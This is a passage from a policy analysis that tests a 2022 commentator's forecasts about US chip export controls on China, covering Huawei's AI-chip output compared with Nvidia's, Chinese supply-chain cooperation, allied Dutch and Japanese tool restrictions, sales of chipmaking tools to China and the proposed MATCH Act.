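| 2025, McGuire | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | About 5% |
| 2026, McGuire | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 4% |
| 2027, McGuire | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 2% |
| 2026, Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |

McGuire projects that Huawei will make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, while Nvidia will make a little over twice as many. Huawei's share still falls in this projection because Nvidia's average chip improves roughly five times as much as Huawei's over the two years. If the chips kept their relative quality, Huawei's share would more than double. Huawei's 2026 chips even have slightly weaker specifications than the 910C.

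McGuire's generous case has held up reasonably well as a production estimate. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, four times the 200,000 the US Commerce Department had predicted for all of China. His middle case was 400,000, so he may have been too pessimistic about Huawei's output, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on those numbers.

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This isn't comparable with the 4 percent figure for 2026, which includes chips with foreign HBM and slower memory. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead would shrink from about 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 to 100 times in 2028 as CXMT expands. The absolute gap would still grow, because Nvidia's annual output would rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to almost 100 million in 2028,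 when Huawei's would reach about 1 million.

SemiAnalysis makes the best case for expecting more from China. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, more than enough for a large domestic market. But McGuire cites the same firm's estimate that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, even though it had up to 1.5 million dies. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast CXMT can expand and how much memory Huawei can smuggle. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

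More recent figures from China are higher. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites a TrendForce forecast that China will ship 5 million high-end AI chips in 2026. Counts from the research firm IDC in the same article make this look optimistic. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, 28 percent of the market, which implies about 2 million from all suppliers, including Nvidia, in those six months. Huawei has also brought forward its next main chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma 2026), also in the *Global Times*. If Huawei meets that date, the gap in quality will be somewhat smaller in 2027 than McGuire assumed.

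For the years after that, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its technique for stacking layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei started with phone chips in 2026, and its first folded Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack denser layers two years earlier, in 2028. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and without them SMIC probably can't get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade. These limits support Sheehan's second forecast, that the effects would remain deep four to ten years out, though that period has barely begun.

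### Did the controls make Chinese companies work together?

Sheehan expected the controls to push Chinese designers, fabs and toolmakers into co-engineering, and there are now many examples. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei develops manufacturing processes with SMIC and is building its own fabs. According to TrendForce, JHICC, a memory maker on the Entity List, lets Chinese toolmakers test new machines on a working production line.

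The state is directing some of this cooperation. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to its rival Hua Hong because the government told it to. Hua Hong was expected to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026 (heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*). In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, except on advanced lines where no adequate Chinese machine existed.

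Much of China's chip drive predates the October 2022 controls. Huawei, China's best chip designer, had been the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process. It lost access to TSMC in 2020 under earlier controls, which pushed it towards SMIC. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added a second fund of about 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. Annual reports from Naura, the country's largest chip toolmaker, show sales rising from about 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 15 billion in 2022 and 30 billion in 2024. Sales grew slightly faster in the first two years than in the next two.

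So the 2022 rules probably widened a shift that was already under way. They mainly extended Huawei's problem to every other Chinese chip designer and fab. Alibaba is a recent example of the trade-off in the US bet, which reduces Chinese capability now but sends more money to Chinese suppliers. After Washington tightened the rules on rented chips in November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its 2032 target for data centres because it might not get enough chips, and that it would invest more actively in Chinese computing and its suppliers (Eastland).

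Cooperation between Chinese companies hasn't yet made up for weak partners, as in the case of software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies push it to its limits and report what breaks. Huawei could gain the same advantage from Chinese developers. But when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers couldn't get a training run to finish, even working on site, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI companies are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia when they can.

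Lithography is the weakest part of the Chinese supply chain. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading maker of lithography machines, says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But these are "dry" machines, an older type. For its finest layers, SMIC needs immersion machines, which print through a film of water. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The effort, which Huawei was coordinating, had begun about six years earlier, so the October 2022 rules did not start it either.

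### Would access have kept China dependent?

Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 weaken the argument that selling China good chips keeps it dependent, because a seller has little leverage over a country that is prepared to go without them.

McGuire argued in 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get a better chip. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing still blocked most of them. Beijing may have been bargaining for Blackwell chips, but protecting demand for Huawei's chips now seems at least as good an explanation.

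This doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had never imposed the controls. By 2026 Chinese officials had seen Washington cut off chips, tools, memory and design software, so they had good reason to distrust any new offer. Chinese companies plainly wanted Nvidia's chips, and before 2022 their government let them buy as many as they liked. The dependence Sheehan described was real, but selling chips again in 2026 was not enough to restore it.

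### China's own controls

Sheehan didn't forecast that China would retaliate with its own export controls. In August 2023 Beijing began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and optical equipment and produced mostly in China. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington announced the HBM restrictions. In April 2025 it responded to US tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals needed for powerful magnets. It widened those controls in October 2025, then suspended the expansion a month later under a truce with Washington.

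China's rare-earth controls won it a concession on chips. Ahmad and Wagner recount that in 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip design software to China much more broadly than before. It dropped the new restrictions within two months, under a trade agreement with Beijing that also covered rare earths. The Entity List still kept Huawei from buying the software. Sheehan mentioned that US allies might fear escalation, but he discussed leverage over supplies as something the United States had and China lacked. By 2025 China had enough leverage to make the United States back down over design software, which Allen had listed as one of the four American chokeholds.

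## Did allied governments and companies go along with the controls?

Allied governments joined the controls on chipmaking tools late and only in part, much as Sheehan expected. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted their toolmakers' more advanced machines but left many older ones on sale. By December 2026 the Dutch government was publicly opposing a US bill that would pressure it to go further. Sheehan also forecast that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products to escape US control. There is little sign of that so far, probably because Washington mostly let those companies' own governments regulate them.

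### What Japan and the Netherlands restricted

US, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an unpublished agreement on chipmaking tools in January 2023, and each ally then wrote its own rules. Japan's took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including machines that clean, coat, etch and inspect wafers. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September, in coordination with Washington and Tokyo, according to OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023). They required ASML to get a licence for its newer immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards.

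Japanese toolmakers could sell for more than nine months to Chinese fabs that their American competitors had to avoid, and Dutch toolmakers could do so for nearly eleven. By Rasser and Wolf's estimate, that was long enough to build substitutes for the restricted American machines.

The Dutch hesitated for roughly the reasons Sheehan gave. CEPA, a Washington think tank, said the Dutch government wanted to please its American ally but resented what it saw as bullying. CEPA also said the government didn't want the country's biggest technology company to lose a major source of revenue, and feared that the United States was going too far in isolating China.

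Later changes followed a pattern in which Washington moved first and The Hague caught up:

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for newer immersion DUV machines and some other tools |
| October 2023 | United States | Control over two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i, when bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
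| September 2024 | Netherlands | Its own licences for those two machines |
| December 2024 | United States | The FDPR extended to tools, with exemptions for allies |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |

Several Dutch parties complained that Washington had changed the rules on its own in October 2023, and the trade minister promised to raise the matter in Brussels, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question ASML export restrictions in Brussels*. But eleven months later the government brought its licensing into line with the American restrictions, Reuters reported. This gave the Dutch back the decision on each sale, because the US rule stopped applying once the exporting country controlled the machines itself.

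### Tool sales to China went up

The tool controls did not stop China from buying foreign equipment in record amounts. ASML's sales there rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. American toolmakers sold more as well. The table shows China's share of each company's revenue:

| Company (end of financial year) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
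| ASML (December) | 14% | 26% | 36% | Nearly a third |
| Applied Materials (October) | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research (June) | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to about 44 percent the following year. The US House select committee on China put the five largest chip toolmakers' sales to China at $38 billion in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022.

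Most of this trade was legal. China was building many fabs for older chips, which were largely exempt from the rules, and its chipmakers had good reason to buy machines before the next restriction. Weak demand elsewhere also raised China's share in 2023.

US officials have complained that allies sell China what American companies cannot. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that other countries must not undermine the controls by "backfilling", and threatened to act alone. The sales figures support this complaint only weakly. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so its growth did not come at an American company's expense. Tokyo Electron does compete with Applied Materials and Lam, and the share of its revenue that came from China jumped while theirs were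 flat or falling, but theirs jumped too the year after. We can't tell from these totals who supplied the few advanced fabs that the rules were meant to cut off.

Servicing was the other large gap. SMIC developed its newer processes largely on machines it already owned, so a ban on new sales does little to its existing lines if foreign engineers keep those machines running. American staff had to stop servicing advanced fabs in 2022, but ASML could use engineers who were not US persons. Fortune (2024) reported that Washington sent officials to the Netherlands in April 2024 as part of a push to end this servicing. Washington was still trying to restrict it at the end of 2026.

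### The December 2024 rule and its exemptions

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security finally applied the FDPR to chipmaking tools. It claimed control over certain foreign-made machines going to China, and over a wider range of equipment going to Chinese fabs it named on the Entity List. A machine could fall under the rule just by containing a chip made with American technology, as practically all of them do.

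The Bureau then exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. The rule reached smaller foreign toolmakers and factories that American companies run in South-East Asia, but not Japan and the Netherlands, the two foreign countries that matter most. It still gave Washington a legal basis for controlling ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines, which it could threaten to use in negotiations, without forcing a confrontation.

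### What the MATCH Act would do

Some members of Congress wanted to end that restraint. In April 2026 they introduced the MATCH Act, short for the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days, US agencies list the tools and the Chinese facilities to be covered. The tools must include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, along with several kinds of etching and deposition equipment.
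2. Washington asks allies to refuse sales of those tools anywhere in China, and to refuse both sales and servicing of almost any equipment at the listed facilities.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier country has done this or name those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. For the countries they name, the agencies impose the controls themselves.

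Besides advanced fabs, the listed facilities would include any that Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or controls, as well as those of companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with them. According to a statement from Senate Democrats, the list also covers all facilities run by SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. The act defines servicing to include remote software updates and training. It exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China and would expire after five years.

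Supporters of the controls argue that gaps in allied restrictions have kept China's chip industry advancing. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used them to make advanced chips through repeated exposures. It predicts that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. The first point fits what is known about SMIC's methods. The prediction is more speculative, because Chinese technicians have had years to learn to maintain the machines, and nobody outside China seems to know how well they can do it.

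ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has countered that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). He is repeating the old argument about capabilities and leverage, and his company has a great deal of money at stake.

### The European objections

The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico in November that such measures were "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reports. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). His warning about ASML looks too strong for the April text, which has an exception for foreign-owned fabs. JP Morgan estimated a smaller loss, cutting its forecast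 for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

Sjoerdsma also said he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, he said, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. Ma (2026) reports these remarks, citing Reuters, in the *Global Times* article *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

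Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands when EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November, according to Politico's reporting as cited in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own industrial interest, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with key parts. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's existing controls did not leak. His claim about leaks can be true even if FDD Action is right about the hundreds of DUV machines, because ASML sold machines that the rules allowed at the time. The two sides disagree about what the controls should cover as well as who should decide.

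The Netherlands accepts some technology controls on China. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly in the hope of persuading Congress that ASML needed no more restrictions. This is close to the position Sheehan described in 2022, in which allies share some of Washington's concern about China but disagree about how far controls should go. He was less clear about how often allies would give way to Washington. The Dutch tightened their rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

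### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was close to becoming law as of 7 December 2026. A House committee had approved a version by July, when the Senate was preparing to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). Semafor reported that the White House still opposed it in August. Support grew in November after reports linked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

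On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill. The sponsors then needed no further approval from congressional leaders, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress was due to vote later that month. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026), and the Dutch minister Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington.

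Negotiators have already softened one provision. Faisal reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas the original provision banned servicing them. In *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, Darroch (2026) still described servicing as barred on 7 December, which matches the April text. The change may matter little if officials reject requests by default.

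### Did companies remove American parts?

Sheehan's forecast about companies is inconsistent. He notes that the 2022 tool ban lacked the FDPR's worldwide reach, yet he expects foreign toolmakers to remove the American parts "that make them subject to FDPR". In 2022 Tokyo Electron could generally ship a machine from Japan to a Chinese fab without a US licence, so it would have gained little by removing American parts for that reason.

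Some other US rules did reach foreign tools at the time. The most general one applied to a foreign-made machine bound for China if

value of controlled American content ÷ value of the machine > 25%

This gave toolmakers a reason to keep their American content low, but not to eliminate it. The Huawei-specific version of the FDPR could cover tools used to make Huawei's chips. The limits on US persons applied wherever a machine came from, but a company could deal with them by changing its staff.

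The argument works better for fabs. The 2022 rules did apply the FDPR to a Taiwanese or South Korean fab making advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer. Sheehan estimated that a fab outside China and free of US restrictions would take four to six years, and companies had reportedly begun planning for one after the earlier Huawei controls. Such a fab would be due between 2024 and 2026 if the estimate is counted from those controls in May 2020, or between October 2026 and October 2028 if it is counted from his commentary.

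No such fab has come to light. The estimate is about how long the project would take if someone attempted it, so the lack of a fab doesn't refute it. A company like TSMC has little reason to try, because it would have to replace its American equipment and risk losing its American customers to win back Chinese ones.

The leading toolmakers haven't stopped using American technology either. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that all the tools at issue, from ASML's lithography machines to Tokyo Electron's etchers, still rely on some of it. ASML's light-source business is in San Diego. A company might not disclose that it was reducing its American content, so smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. But the exemptions gave Japanese and Dutch toolmakers little reason to make expensive changes.

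The MATCH Act would give toolmakers a reason to remove American parts, but it would also make escaping the controls much harder. It would lower the 25 percent threshold to zero and cover any machine containing a chip presumably made with American equipment. A toolmaker that carried out the redesign Sheehan had in mind and removed every American part would still need chips from a fab with no American tools, and nobody has built such a fab.

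### The satellite comparison

Sheehan supports this forecast with the satellite industry, where the US share of exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later. The figures seem to come from the American aerospace industry, which used them in its campaign for looser rules. They are a poor measure of the effect of export controls. Congress did not move commercial satellites to the stricter controls for weapons until March 1999, four years into the period, and the Clinton administration had loosened the rules in 1996. Demand for commercial satellites also collapsed after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. Countries sold so few satellites each year that a handful of orders could shift the shares considerably.

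The controls did cause some of the damage. Under the weapons rules, a single American part of any value could put a whole foreign satellite under US control. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites without controlled American parts, so Chinese rockets could launch them. Avoiding those parts proved difficult. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports, and some of its parts had ended up in satellites marketed as free of controlled American parts.

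Chipmaking tools differ from satellites in several ways, most of which weaken the comparison. The satellite rules also burdened sales to friendly countries, which gave European buyers their own reasons to avoid American parts, while the tool controls are aimed at China. Europe could already build complete satellites of similar quality, whereas no country can equip an advanced fab alone. American toolmakers have also seen no decline comparable to the satellite makers', and their sales to China rose after 2022. But China is a far bigger customer for chipmaking tools than it was for Western satellites, so the reward for escaping US control would be larger. The MATCH Act would make the two cases more alike, because its zero threshold resembles the old satellite rule.
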